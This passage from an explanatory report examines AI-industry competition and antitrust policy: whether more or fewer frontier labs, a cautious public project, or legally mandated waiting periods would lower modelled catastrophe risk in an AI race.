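Corrigan argues for more competitors. Large companies spend more on research but tend to improve what they already sell, while small ones have more reason to try something different. If a few American labs all build ever-larger language models, they may share the same weaknesses and miss another approach. Corrigan cites DeepSeek, whose models rivalled American ones while costing less. A more varied American industry might have produced such a competitor.

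The history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, supports part of this argument. Bell Labs invented the answering machine, but AT&T kept it off the market for fear of harming its telephone business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T freely license more than 7,800 patents, and later innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. But Corrigan acknowledges that AT&T's monopoly profits had also paid for much of the original research. Because patents protect AI models poorly, a similar settlement with an AI lab would have to open up something else.

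The main objection is that more frontier labs could make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes help, and UChicago Harris reports that giving the remaining firms more resources as well could let them pursue both safety and capability. In the previous section's simplified model, going from four firms to two and doubling each remaining firm's resources reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 26.1% to 22.1%. That is a small benefit to weigh against higher prices and a greater concentration of power.

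The two proposals conflict less if we consider the parts of the market separately. Corrigan wants open distribution channels, more competition among suppliers of computing power, and fairer conditions for model developers. Open distribution could help companies that build products on existing models without increasing the number of frontier labs. Cheaper computing power would help both those companies and frontier labs.

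Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also study a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. The table shows the same simplified version with such a project added. The project is as large as one of the four original firms and commits to spending only 10% of its resources on speed.

| Market | Private firms' spending on speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four private firms | 26.1% | 26.1% |
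| A fifth private firm enters | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| A cautious public project enters | 26.2% | 24.8% |
| A cautious public project replaces one firm | 25.2% | 23.4% |

When the public project enters as a fifth competitor, the risk falls because the project might win, but the private firms hardly change their behavior. They become more careful only when the project replaces one of them. The benefit also depends on the project staying cautious. A government worried about a foreign rival might order it to hurry, which would make it resemble a fifth private firm.

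A private lab could have a similar effect by committing to caution, because in the model its competitors respond by slowing down. Anthropic's 14-day wait is weaker than such a commitment, since Parekh reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments. Amodei relies more on what Anthropic's essays call a "Race to the Top". Recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in adopting it. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading lab, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

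### What antitrust law allows

Labs that agree to slow down, or to do research together, risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for one.

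In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could explain, for example, that labs may share safety test results but may not agree on release dates. An exemption broad enough to cover release dates could also protect talks about prices. However, guidance does not stop private parties from suing, as the subscribers did.

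A law requiring every frontier lab to wait would avoid much of the problem, because the labs would not need an agreement with one another. It would also bind any lab that preferred to keep racing. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", but VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that eleven weeks of appeals had produced no new laws.
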